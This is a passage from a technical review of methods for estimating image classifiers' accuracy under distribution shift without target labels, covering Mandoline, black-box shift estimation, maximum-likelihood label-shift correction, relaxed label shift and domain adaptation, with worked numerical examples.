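Mandoline learns the weights with the log-linear form of KLIEP. It fits one coefficient for each attribute, plus one for each pair that the user marks as related. Ten attributes with no marked pairs therefore need ten coefficients instead of 1,024 group shares. This reduction relies on the assumption that any association between two unmarked attributes is equally strong in source and target. If rain came mainly by day in the test set but mainly at night for customers, the user would have to mark light and rain as a pair.

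Attribute functions make mistakes, so Mandoline accepts a small table for each function that lists the probability of each true value for each recorded value. It averages the weights over the possible true values. The user supplies separate tables for the source and target data because the same detector can have a different precision in each. Suppose a detector flags 90% of night images and wrongly flags 10% of daylight images. If it flags 18% of the test images and 42% of the target images, only half of the flagged test images show night, compared with 86% of the flagged target images.

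However, correcting the weights does not fully solve the problem. The sign classifier is right on 85% of flagged test images and 94.8% of the others, because each group mixes day and night images. Post-stratifying on the flag gives 0.42 × 85 + 0.58 × 94.8 = 90.7%, which removes only 2.3 of the six points of bias. With exactly correct tables, Mandoline's weights are 2.33 for flagged images and 0.71 for the rest, the same as without any correction, so the estimate stays at 90.7%. The correction changes the weights only if the detector's error rates differ between source and target. Recovering the true accuracy of 87% would also require correcting the accuracy measured in each group.

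Chen and colleagues prove an error bound with three terms. One covers hidden properties, one covers mistakes in the correction tables, and one covers sampling error, which is proportional to the largest weight and shrinks as 1/√n. None of them covers the error in the night-detector example, where the tables are right. Writing g for the recorded properties and h for the hidden ones, the hidden-property term is

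target average over g of Σ |t(h|g) − s(h|g)|,

where the sum runs over the values of h. It measures how much the hidden properties have changed among images that look the same on the recorded ones. In the rain example, half of the customers' night images show rain and only 10% of the night images in the test set do. If nothing else changed, the term is 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.32, or 32 points. The actual bias was eight points, and it would have been 16 even if the model had read every dry sign at night and no rainy one. To calculate the term, the developers would need to know how much rain each set contains, and if they knew that, rain would not be hidden.

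Chen and colleagues tested Mandoline on images using CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and models that classify faces as male or female. They set the share of blurry faces to 1% in the source images and 30% in the target images. The ResNet-50 models averaged about 97.5% accuracy on sharp faces and 91% on blurry ones. They gave Mandoline one attribute, the dataset's blur label. With a single yes-or-no attribute and no noise correction, Mandoline reduces to post-stratification, and 0.7 × 97.5 + 0.3 × 91 gives 95.6%, which matches the models' average accuracy on the target images. The other weighting methods in the table used network features.

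| Average estimation error (points) | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.96 | 1.74 |
| Kernel mean matching | 1.97 | 1.76 |
| Least-squares importance fitting | 1.97 | 1.76 |
| Domain classifier | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Mandoline | 0.16 | 0.16 |

These results show that attribute weights can work better than feature weights when the attribute is right. They provide little evidence about whether a developer would find the right attribute, because the experimenters created the shift and then gave the method the label they had used to create it.

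Mandoline's harder tests used text. In one, the model predicted whether one sentence follows from another, and the target data consisted of sentence pairs designed to cause errors. The estimation error was 16.9 points with one attribute and 5.9 with four. Also adding the output of a domain classifier reduced it to 0.6. The researchers could measure this improvement because they had the target labels. A developer without those labels could add the same attributes and see the estimate change, but would not know when to stop adding them.

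### Four conditions for correcting a non-random sample

Goldman and Tsotsos doubt that corrections of this kind can work for images at all. They list four conditions from survey statistics:

1. The recorded attributes completely determine the probability that an image enters the sample.
2. Every image in the target has some chance of entering it.
3. Given the attributes, images enter independently of one another.
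4. A separate sample or census shows how common the attributes are in the target.

They consider the third condition the least important. The first requires a sufficient set of attributes, which they call daunting to find. Datasets collected from the internet fail the second, because they cannot include images that are not online. They see the fourth as the biggest obstacle, since nobody has a census of the images in a domain and random samples are rarely practical.

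The first condition is stricter than necessary. Wu, whose review is their source for the list, requires only that selection be independent of the outcome once the attributes are known. For a test set, the outcome is whether the model gets an image right. If a company sent its cars out only on Tuesdays and signs are no harder to read on Tuesdays, the developers do not need to record the day. Wu adds that developers cannot test even this weaker condition from the sample alone.

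Mandoline's result means that the second condition, overlap, need only hold for attributes that affect accuracy. Photographs that never appear online don't bias the estimate if the test set contains others with the same relevant attributes and the model is equally accurate on both. The estimate then depends more on the first condition. Wu makes a similar point about quota surveys, which can succeed if people who never answer surveys would answer the question similarly to those who do.

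Several test sets can also together cover a target that none of them covers alone. Clémençon, Laforgue and Vogel (2022), in *Fighting Selection Bias in Statistical Learning*, combine biased image databases this way to train models, assuming that the selection rule behind each database is at least approximately known. Their databases must overlap, because otherwise there is no way to determine how much weight each should get. In post-stratification, the weights come from the unlabelled target images, so a daylight-only test set and a night-only one would be enough.

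Developers can often satisfy the fourth condition once a system is in use. If the sign classifier's developers keep every thousandth image from their customers' cameras, they have something close to a random sample of the target. They need to record only the attributes of these images, which is much cheaper than expert labelling when the task is medical or taxonomic. Before deployment, when developers most need a forecast, they have no such sample. They would have to take the shares from traffic statistics or a pilot project, and the estimate would then apply to the conditions described by those sources.

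### ImageNet-v2 and the problem of noisy attributes

Weighting by even a well-chosen attribute can give a wrong estimate if the attribute is measured imprecisely. The best-known case is ImageNet-v2, a test set that Benjamin Recht and colleagues built in 2019 by repeating the procedure used for the original ImageNet test images. ImageNet's creators had collected candidate pictures with image search engines and shown each one, with a proposed label, to several online workers. They kept the pictures whose label a convincing majority accepted. The share of workers who accept a picture's label is called its selection frequency. A low value suggests that the picture is confusing or the label is wrong, and models make more mistakes on such pictures.

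Recht and colleagues collected new candidate pictures from Flickr and had about ten workers judge each one, along with a subset of the original test images. For each class, they chose ten new pictures with the same spread of selection frequencies as the originals. If 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, so did four of the ten new ones. The average selection frequency was 71% for the original images and 73% for the new ones, yet models were 11 to 14 points less accurate on the new set.

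Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of this drop to regression to the mean. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of the share of all workers who would accept a label. Unlike the Flickr candidates, the original images had already passed a quality filter, so a candidate's high score was more likely to be due to luck than the same score for an original.

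Suppose every picture is either clear or vague, and workers accept clear ones 90% of the time and vague ones 50%. The original test set is 90% clear, and the pool of candidates for the new one is 30% clear. Three workers judge each picture. Among pictures that all three accept, 98% of the originals are clear but only 71% of the candidates are. If candidates are chosen so that the new set has the same distribution of acceptances as the original, the new set is 54% clear. A model that is right on 90% of clear pictures and 60% of vague ones then scores 87% on the original set and 76% on the new one, although its accuracy on each kind is the same in both sets.

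The recorded judgements would not reveal the problem, because they match by design, but a fresh group of workers would accept 86% of the original pictures and 71% of the new ones. Using more workers per picture reduces the bias. With ten workers, 77% of the new pictures would be clear, and the model's accuracy on the two sets would differ by about four points.

Engstrom and colleagues ran this check on the real images, with 40 new workers per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Both figures were higher than before, probably because the researchers screened the workers, but the new set now scored lower than the original. When they also repeated the matching on Recht and colleagues' data with five workers per picture instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if the explanation is right.

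They then post-stratified the new set by grouping its images by how many of the 40 workers had accepted them and weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the original set. This cut the average accuracy drop across models from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Because 40 judgements per image still give a noisy estimate, they tried two more corrections. The jackknife, which estimates bias from how a result changes when one worker's answers are left out, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true selection frequencies reduced it to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

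Noise in the attribute therefore accounted for about 8.1 of the 11.7 points. Some of the rest may come from differences between workers that the analysis ignores. The original images had also passed two rounds of filtering, years apart, while the new images had passed only the second. A real difference between the image sets, or overfitting to the original test set, could explain what remains.

The case also tests attribute weighting on a shift that nobody designed. The new set's raw score underestimates accuracy on the original ImageNet by 11.7 points on average. Post-stratifying on selection frequency, an attribute known to predict accuracy well, would reduce the error to 5.7 points, or 3.6 after correcting for noise, compared with 0.16 on CelebA. Selection frequency is also unusually hard to obtain, because workers can judge an image only against a proposed label, which unlabelled target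 images don't have.

### Attributes from vision-language models

Most photographs come with no record of light, weather or blur, but vision-language models can now supply one. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to choose which of several descriptions best fits each image. The paper uses these labels to find groups of images on which a vision model does badly, but post-stratification could use the same labels to estimate target accuracy.

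They also correct the error measured in each group for CLIP's mistakes. Let e₁ be the model's error on images that CLIP assigns to a group and e₀ its error on the rest. Let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of those two sets that CLIP has assigned correctly, which the researchers estimate by checking 60 images per attribute by hand. Then

corrected group error = [e₁ × p₀ − e₀ × (1 − p₁)] / (p₁ + p₀ − 1).

For the night detector, e₁ is 15%, e₀ is 5.2%, p₁ is 0.5 and p₀ is 0.988. The formula gives 25%, the classifier's true error at night. The same calculation for daylight gives 5%.

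The target share needs its own correction. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, use the standard one for an imperfect test:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

For the night detector, this is (0.42 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 40%. Combining the two corrections gives the right answer, 87%. Mohammad and Younis measured their detector's error rates on 650 to 1,200 labelled items from the target, so their method still needs target labels.

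The group correction assumes that, among images that really have the attribute, the model's mistakes are unrelated to CLIP's. This is doubtful when blur or darkness confuses both, and Gannamaneni and colleagues found that it does not always hold. They tested the correction on CelebA, where the true attributes are known, with a model that should have recognised every portrait as a person but often named an object when the subject wore a hat. For women in hats, the true error was 69%, compared with 38% in the group CLIP had labelled and 61% after correction. Across the seven groups that ranked worst after correction, the correction reduced the average gap from the true error from 16 percentage points to 10. The corrected error was too high in six of the seven, though ranking groups by corrected error tends to select those where it is too high.

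CLIP is also less reliable on the images where attributes matter most. Earlier work by the same group found that CLIP labelled gender, skin colour and age well in portraits but did worse on pedestrians in street scenes, who are often far away, poorly lit or partly hidden.

Mohammad and Younis use attributes to choose between vision-language models that answer yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. Such models often make mistakes when the surroundings suggest an object that is missing, such as a remote control in a living room. To score a model, the method multiplies its extra error on misleading questions by the share of such questions in the target data, then adds its error on ordinary questions. With one source of misleading questions, this is post-stratification with two groups. Instead of finding labelled images for the misleading group, the researchers make them by erasing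 the object from 100 source images and leaving its surroundings in place. Such editing could fill a gap in a test set, provided that the model reacts to edited images as it does to real ones.

On new images from two collections where most questions were misleading, the model chosen by this score had an error of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% for the model with the lowest source error. On a third collection, COCO, the method did not help, although the researchers had predicted it would. These results show how well the score selects a model but don't show how closely it predicts accuracy.

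Vision-language models can also suggest which attributes to record. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) computes the average score of each image collection on many attributes, then subtracts one collection's averages from the other's. The differences rank the attributes that became more or less common, using only unlabelled images. For a version of ImageNet made up of artistic renderings, the attributes that became more common included "cartoon" and "painting". The ranking doesn't show whether a change affects the model, so an irrelevant attribute, such as a date stamp, could rank first.

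Long lists of attributes again produce groups with too few images. *HiBug2* (2025) lists the number of attribute combinations and the quality of the attributes as remaining difficulties in finding groups on which a model performs poorly. Nine yes-or-no attributes define 162 groups, even if each group uses only one or two of them. Attributes that describe a whole image are also poorly suited to object detection and segmentation. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that failures in these tasks often depend on how objects relate to one another, as when a parked van hides half of a pedestrian.

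### When classes and attributes change together

Post-stratification on attributes also fails if class frequencies change within a group and the model finds some classes harder than others. Sparse joint shift, the assumption mentioned earlier from a different team of Chen and colleagues, allows for this. With y for the class, x_I for the few features that change and x_R for all the others, it requires that

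t(x_R | x_I, y) = s(x_R | x_I, y).

The importance weight then depends only on the class and the changed features. Besides label shift, the assumption covers covariate shift confined to a few features.

For the melanoma clinic, suppose x_I is the lamp, bright or dim, and x_R is the lesion's outline. Under either lamp, 80% of melanomas and 20% of moles have an irregular outline. The test set contains equal numbers of melanomas and moles under each lamp. At the clinic, half of the photographs were taken under each lamp, and the outline is irregular in 68% of the bright photographs and 32% of the dim ones. If q is the share of melanomas under a given lamp, the share of irregular outlines is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q). Setting this equal to 0.68 for the bright lamp and 0.32 for the dim one gives melanoma shares of 80% and 20%. The method is a label shift calculation within each group.

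Suppose the model misses 40% of melanomas under the bright lamp and is wrong on 10% of all other images. Its error rate is 17.5% on the test set and 22% at the clinic. Weighting on the lamp alone would miss this increase, because each lamp still accounts for half of the images. A label shift method that used only outlines would miss it too, because half of the lesions are still irregular.

The calculation works because outlines differ between melanomas and moles. With more classes, the distribution of the unchanged features in one class must not be a weighted sum of their distributions in the others, a condition called linear independence. Because the developer does not know which features changed, this condition must still hold after also removing any other small set of features that might have changed. If more than half of the features may change, the true set and a wrong guess can together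 include all of them, so no features remain to tell the classes apart.

Chen and colleagues' estimator, SEES, estimates weights that depend on the class and at most a few features. It reweights the source data, sums over the classes, and compares the resulting mix of features with the mix in the unlabelled target data. For features with a few possible values, it solves a least-squares problem for every small set of features that may have changed and keeps the best fit. This version also uses the model's prediction as a feature. For continuous features, it minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two mixes, with a penalty that discourages weights from depending on many features.

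In one experiment, the model predicted the results of COVID-19 tests. The researchers raised the share of positive results from 40% to 80% among older people and to 50% among younger people. The true change in accuracy was 15.5 points. SEES estimated 16.7, a standard label shift method estimated 26.3, and KLIEP, which assumes covariate shift, estimated 1.6.

On three datasets with real changes between states or years, the version of SEES for continuous features had typical errors of 1.7 to 2.9 points, compared with 2.1 to 5.2 for the label shift method and 3.4 to 5.2 for KLIEP. The 66% reduction in error mentioned earlier was relative to KLIEP on insurance data. The label shift method's error on the same data was 2.1 points, only slightly above the 1.7 of the continuous version of SEES and slightly below the 2.2 of the other version. SEES became less accurate as more features changed at once.

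All of these datasets are tables with named columns. A developer could use SEES on photographs by replacing the columns with attributes from a vision-language model. Mistakes in an attribute that stays unchanged would do little harm if they were equally common in source and target for a given class and lamp. Mistakes in recording the lamp would mix the two groups, as the night detector did, and could bias the class frequencies estimated within them.

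## Weighting by class frequencies

The melanoma clinic with two lamps needed a separate estimate of the class frequencies for each lamp. Under label shift, one estimate is enough for all the images, because an image's importance weight depends only on its class. A model with ten classes needs ten weights, regardless of image resolution.

Weighting by class frequencies avoids most of the problems of weighting by pixels. No weight can exceed one divided by the class's share of the test set, so if n test images are spread evenly over k classes, exact weights leave an effective sample size of at least about n/k. A date stamp or heavier compression doesn't distort the estimate as long as it doesn't change the model's predictions. The remaining difficulty is that developers have to infer the target's class frequencies from the model's predictions.

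### Black-box shift estimation

Suppose an ecologist has a detector that flags camera-trap images containing an animal. The test set is half animals and half empty scenes. The detector flags 80% of the animal images and 5% of the empty ones, so its test accuracy is 87.5%. In the field it flags 12.5% of all images. If a share q of the field images show an animal, label shift implies

0.8q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.125,

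which gives q = 10%. The weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for animals and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for empty scenes, and the estimated field accuracy is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 95 = 93.5%. The detector does better in the field than on the test set because most field images are empty, and it is better at those.

In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) extend this calculation to any number of classes and call the general method black-box shift estimation.

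1. Run the model on labelled source images that it did not train on. Record C_ij, the share of these images that the model assigns to class i and that belong to class j.
2. Run the model on the unlabelled target images and record μ_i, the share it assigns to class i.
3. Solve the linear system Cw = μ for the weights w, one per class.
4. Give every test image of class j the weight w_j and take the weighted average of correctness.

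The linear system follows from label shift in one step. A prediction depends only on the image, so if the images within class j have not changed, the model assigns the same share of them to class i as before. Writing s and t for source and target probabilities,

μ_i = Σ_j t(predicted i | class j) × t(j) = Σ_j s(predicted i | class j) × t(j) = Σ_j C_ij × t(j)/s(j).

For the camera trap, the row of C for flagged images is (0.4, 0.025), and 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.025 × 1.8 = 0.125, as required. With two classes, the method reduces to the standard correction for an imperfect test, which the night-detector example also used. Lipton and colleagues trace it to epidemiology in the 1960s and prove that it works for high-dimensional images and for models that are biased or inaccurate.

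They prove that the estimated weights converge to the true ones if label shift holds, every target class also occurs in the source, and C is invertible. With n labelled and m unlabelled images, the squared error of the weights is, with high probability, at most a constant times

(1/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m),

where σ, the smallest singular value of C, measures how far the matrix is from being non-invertible. Both samples matter. With 1,000 test images and 1,000 field images, the ecologist's estimate of the animal share has a standard error of 1.8 points and the estimate of accuracy has one of 0.8 points. A million field images would reduce these only to 1.2 and 0.7, because most of the remaining error comes from measuring the false-alarm rate on 500 empty test images.

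### A new background

Now suppose the field camera faces tall grass that moves in the wind, and the detector raises false alarms on 10% of empty scenes instead of 5%. It still finds 80% of the animals and still flags 12.5% of all images. The correct equation is 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.125.

| | False alarms on empty scenes | Share of images with an animal | Share of flags that are right | Accuracy |
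|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed by the method | 5% | 10% | 64% | 93.5% |
| True with the new background | 10% | 3.6% | 23% | 89.6% |

The ecologist sees only the flags and would report 93.5% in either case. There are as many unknown weights as predicted classes, so the equations fit exactly, with none left over to test whether label shift holds. Only a flag rate below 5% or above 80% would rule out label shift.

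The images contain more information than the flags. Lipton and colleagues suggest testing whether the weighted source images match the target images in other features, and this test might well detect the grass. But it would detect the grass just as easily if the grass had left the false-alarm rate at 5%. The unlabelled images can therefore give reason to doubt the 93.5% figure, but they cannot show that the correct figure is 89.6%.

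### The maximum-likelihood method

The basic form of black-box shift estimation treats an image that the model flags with 51% confidence the same as one that it flags with 99%. An older method, from *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002), uses the model's probabilities to estimate the class frequencies that make the target images most likely. It uses expectation-maximisation, a general algorithm for fitting models with missing data, which here are the target labels.

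1. Start with the source class frequencies as a guess for the target.
2. For each target image, multiply the model's probability for each class by the guessed target frequency divided by the source frequency. Rescale the results so that they sum to 1.
3. Average these adjusted probabilities over all target images. The averages are the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

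Suppose the ecologist's detector gives flagged images a 94.1% chance of containing an animal and all other images a 17.4% chance, and both values are correct for the balanced test set. The estimated share of images with animals starts at 50%, moves to 27.0%, 17.0% and 13.2%, then settles at 10%. With only two possible outputs, the method uses the same information as black-box shift estimation and gives the same answer.

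Saerens and colleagues warned that the algorithm might stop at a local maximum. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, proved that it cannot be trapped in this way. The quantity it maximises is, up to a constant,

Σ over target images x of log Σ_j w_j × p(j|x),

where p(j|x) is the model's probability for class j. This is a sum of logarithms of linear functions, which is concave, so any local maximum is also the global one.

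The method's weakness is that it needs calibrated probabilities: among source images to which the model gives an 80% chance of some class, 80% must belong to it. Neural networks are often overconfident. In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) work out the effect for a simple model with two equally common source classes. If the model is right on 80% of each class but always reports 90% confidence, and one class makes up 10% of the target, the method's estimate of that class's share converges to 20%, so more target images would not correct the error.

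### Why probabilities give more precise estimates

Garg, Wu and colleagues show that the two methods solve the same problem with different summaries of the image. Under label shift, any summary z computed from the image keeps its distribution within each class, so the right weights satisfy

Σ_j s(z, j) × w_j = t(z) for every value of z.

Black-box shift estimation uses the predicted class as z and solves the equations directly. The maximum-likelihood method uses the full list of probabilities, which has too many possible values for a linear system, so it finds the closest fit instead. It converges to the true weights if the probabilities are calibrated and the model's outputs differ enough between classes. For a calibrated model, the second condition holds exactly when the confusion matrix built from its probabilities is invertible. The error from having only m target images shrinks as 1/√m,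 but adding images does not reduce the error from miscalibration.

To find out why the maximum-likelihood method tends to be more precise than black-box shift estimation, the researchers gave it only the coarse probabilities that a confusion matrix supplies. The two methods then did about equally well on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and artificial data. With the full calibrated probabilities, the maximum-likelihood method's mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower. Its advantage therefore comes from the finer outputs, not from maximising a likelihood.

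Alexandari and colleagues measured how much calibration matters on three image tasks. They changed the class frequencies by resampling, so label shift held by construction. For the two CIFAR datasets, they drew strongly uneven class frequencies at random. For photographs of the retina, they raised the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 90%. Their calibration step uses held-out source images to adjust the model's overall confidence and add a correction for each class. The table gives the median squared error of the estimated weights at the largest sample sizes.

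| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Diabetic retinopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, uncalibrated | 0.0080 | 1.72 | 0.057 |
| Black-box, predicted classes | 0.0013 | 0.59 | 0.049 |
| Black-box, uncalibrated probabilities | 0.0009 | 0.44 | 0.026 |
| Black-box, calibrated probabilities | 0.0010 | 0.30 | 0.014 |
| Maximum likelihood, calibrated | 0.0002 | 0.12 | 0.010 |

Maximum likelihood goes from worst to best in every column. For CIFAR-100, where each class makes up about 1% of the source, the last row still means a typical error of about a third of a percentage point in each class's share. Such errors affect the accuracy estimate only if the model is more accurate on some classes than on others.

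This ranking does not always hold. On CIFAR-100 with mild shifts and the most data, a version of the black-box method regularised to pull the weights towards 1 did slightly better than calibrated maximum likelihood. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) introduces a method that beat maximum likelihood on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at every level of shift tested. This method also assumes that the appearance of each class stays the same.

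### Estimating calibration error without target labels

A change in class frequencies alters most measures of performance, not only accuracy. In an example from *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), a classifier's Matthews correlation, a measure of agreement between predictions and labels, falls from 0.70 to 0.56 when the class frequencies change, even though its sensitivity stays at 80% and its specificity at 90%. Calibration also changes. The ecologist's detector assigns flagged images a 94.1% chance of showing an animal, which is correct for the test set, but only 64% of flagged field images show one.

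*Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) uses class weights to measure this gap. For each class, the method groups images by the probability the model gives that class. For each group, it takes the share of all source images that are in the group and belong to the class, multiplies it by the class weight, and divides by the share of all target images that are in the group. The result estimates the percentage of the group's target images that belong to the class, which for flagged camera-trap images is 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.125 = 64%. The calibration error summarises how far these estimates are from the model's predicted probabilities.

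They tested the method on long-tailed versions of CIFAR. The rarest class had a tenth as many source images as the most common one, while the target was balanced. A ResNet-20's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 78.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.2% to 44.8% on CIFAR-100. They also used iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap photographs, with a target balanced over 20 species. The table shows some of the calibration errors, multiplied by 100.

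| Dataset and network | Source | Target, measured with labels | Target, estimated without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 0.90 | 1.04 | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| iWildCam, ResNet-50 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.13 |
| iWildCam, ViT-Large | 0.75 | 1.08 | 1.38 |

The estimates are usually closer to the truth than the uncorrected source values, but there are exceptions. For ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, the source value was slightly more accurate, and on iWildCam the estimate was too high for all four networks tested. In a comparison on long-tailed CIFAR-100, the regularised black-box weights gave better results than calibrated maximum likelihood, which usually ranks higher. The iWildCam test is also easier than its subject suggests, because the researchers drew source and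 target from the same distribution and then changed only the mix of species, without introducing new backgrounds.

### When the class frequencies cannot be recovered

Even if label shift holds exactly, a weak model may not separate the classes well enough to estimate their frequencies precisely. A detector that flags 30% of animals and 25% of empty scenes has a nearly singular confusion matrix. To estimate the share of images with animals, the ecologist would have to divide by 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05, which multiplies any error in the flag rate by 20. If 10% of field images showed animals, a random sample of 1,000 field images would give a standard error of 28 percentage points for the estimated animal share and 12 for the estimated accuracy, even if the test set gave the 30% and 25% rates exactly.

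Rare source classes cause the same problem even for an excellent model. For a perfect classifier, σ equals the share of the rarest class in the source, so the error bound grows as that share shrinks. If the model never predicts a class, the matrix has a row of zeros and no inverse. Lipton and colleagues suggest using probabilities in place of predicted classes, or merging classes that the model cannot separate. Merging loses the separate class frequencies, so the accuracy estimate is right only if the merged classes keep their relative proportions or the model is equally accurate on them. The system can also return negative weights for classes that are rare in the target, and practitioners usually replace these with zero. In experiments on ImageNet, Popordanoska and colleagues found the weights unreliable when a class had fewer than 20 source images.

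New classes violate the overlap condition. Suppose 20% of the images at a new site show wild boar, and the classifier has no such class. It misclassifies all of them, so its accuracy is at most 80%. The method still divides the boar among the known species. If the weights are non-negative and rescaled to average 1, the estimate is a weighted average of the accuracies measured on those species. So if the classifier is at least 90% accurate on each of them in the test set, the estimate is at least 90%, regardless of how many boar there are.

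### Relaxed label shift

The label shift assumption probably fails most often because appearance changes within a class. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, point out that even disease outbreaks, the standard example of label shift, can violate it. During COVID-19, the share of positive cases changed along with treatment, patient age and the virus itself. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, focus on changes in how images are acquired because they consider these the most direct and significant influence on performance.

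Relaxed label shift lets the class frequencies change freely and the appearance of each class change a little:

distance between s(x|j) and t(x|j) ≤ ε for every class j.

The estimate then becomes a range. If the distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of images, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate can each change by up to ε. With a flag rate of 12.5%, the accuracy of the ecologist's detector could be anywhere from 91.8% to 95.2% if ε is 2 points, and from 89.4% to 97.8% if ε is 5 points. The second range includes the 89.6% for the grassy background. Someone still has to choose ε, and Garg, Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that small values are hard to verify from finite samples.

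Other relaxations restrict the form of the change instead of its size. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) allows the class frequencies to change differently for different values of some recorded features, as sparse joint shift does. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) assumes that t(x|j)/s(x|j) is the same function h(x) for every class. This would hold if night images became four times as common among both animals and empty scenes, and nothing else changed. The maximum-likelihood method would still find the right class frequencies if its probabilities were exactly right for every source image, because h(x) cancels in Bayes' rule. But the accuracy estimate could still be wrong. If the detector raised more false alarms at night, its overall false-alarm rate would be higher than the rate measured on the test set.

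Tests of relaxed label shift mostly combine a natural change in appearance with an artificial change in class frequencies. *RLSbench* does this for 560 pairs of source and target datasets, drawn from 14 collections of images, text and tables. The researchers estimated the class frequencies with label shift methods, although the label shift assumption did not hold, and adjusted the models' predictions accordingly. On images, this improved the accuracy of all the adaptation methods when the frequencies had changed a lot, but slightly harmed three of them when the frequencies had changed little. The quality of the frequency estimates depended on how the appearance of the classes had changed, a relationship the researchers leave to future work to analyse mathematically. A rough estimate of the frequencies can be enough to improve predictions, so these results do not show how accurately weights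 based on the same estimates would correct a test score.

More recent experiments follow the same pattern. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) tests a method that gives each image a set of possible labels on iWildCam, adding random class frequencies to the differences between cameras. For *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025), the researchers considered using CIFAR-10.1, a later recreation of the CIFAR-10 test set, but its images looked too different for a small ε to be plausible. They altered ordinary test images by a controlled amount instead.

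Real camera traps do not offer that control. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, followed 546 cameras, each for at least six months, and found that both the mix of species and the backgrounds changed markedly over time at the same site. They also tested BioCLIP 2, a later version of BioCLIP, without training it on images from any of the sites. Its balanced accuracy was above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162 others. Balanced accuracy counts every species equally, so differences in how common the species are cannot explain the spread. Part of the spread may arise because different species live at each site and some are harder to tell apart. But where the same species is harder to recognise at one camera than at another, reweighting the first camera's test results by class frequency would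 give the wrong accuracy for the second.

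## Adapting the model and then estimating its error

An ecologist whose new camera makes some species harder to recognise could adapt the model instead of reweighting the test results. Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a model on labelled source images and unlabelled target images together, so that it works on the target. The adapted model makes different errors from the original, and the ecologist still has to estimate its accuracy without target labels.

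### Three ways to adapt a model

An image classifier usually has two parts. A feature extractor g turns the image into a list of numbers, and a final layer h chooses a class from those numbers. Many adaptation methods train the extractor to give source and target images similar features. Researchers hope that the final layer, which is trained on source labels, will then work equally well on both.

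Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023), in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, write the general training objective as a classification loss plus an adaptation loss. A method that matches feature distributions might minimise

(1/n_s) Σ loss(h(g(x_i)), y_i) + λ × ‖ (1/n_s) Σ φ(g(x_i)) − (1/n_t) Σ φ(g(x_j)) ‖²,

where i runs over the source images and j over the target images, y_i is a source label, and λ sets how much the second term counts. The second term is the same distance that kernel mean matching minimises. Kernel mean matching changes the weights of the images and leaves their features alone, whereas adaptation changes the features and leaves every image with the same weight.

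Adversarial methods, one of several families that Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021) describe in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, replace the second term with a domain classifier. Training improves the classifier at telling source features from target features while changing the extractor to make that task harder. The best-known version, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), does both in a single training step by reversing the sign of the classifier's training signal before passing it back to the extractor.

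In self-training, the model predicts labels for the target images and then trains on these predictions, often called pseudo-labels. This helps if most pseudo-labels are right, but otherwise it can reinforce the model's mistakes. Related methods reward the model for being confident about each image while predicting many different classes across the images.

None of these objectives uses target labels, so their values would be the same if every target image had a different label. A low value therefore does not measure target accuracy. Accuracy on held-out source images measures how well the adapted model does on the source, not on the target, where it will be used.

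### Perfectly aligned features with every target image wrong

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows how badly this can fail, using an example in which each image is a single number.

1. The source points lie evenly between −1 and 0. Those above −1/2 have label 1 and the rest have label 0.
2. The target points lie evenly between 1 and 2. Those below 3/2 have label 1 and the rest have label 0.
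3. A classifier that answers 1 between −1/2 and 3/2, and 0 elsewhere, is right on every point in both sets.
4. The feature extractor adds 1 to each source point and subtracts 1 from each target point. Both sets now lie evenly between 0 and 1, so their features have exactly the same distribution.
5. In the new features, source points above 1/2 have label 1, but so do target points below 1/2.
6. The classifier that answers 1 above 1/2 therefore has a source error of zero and a target error of 100%.

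For instance, the source point −0.25 has label 1 and the target point 1.75 has label 0, but both have the feature 0.75. Any classifier that uses these features gives both points the same label and is wrong about one of them. Its source error and target error add up to 100%, so reducing the source error increases the target error.

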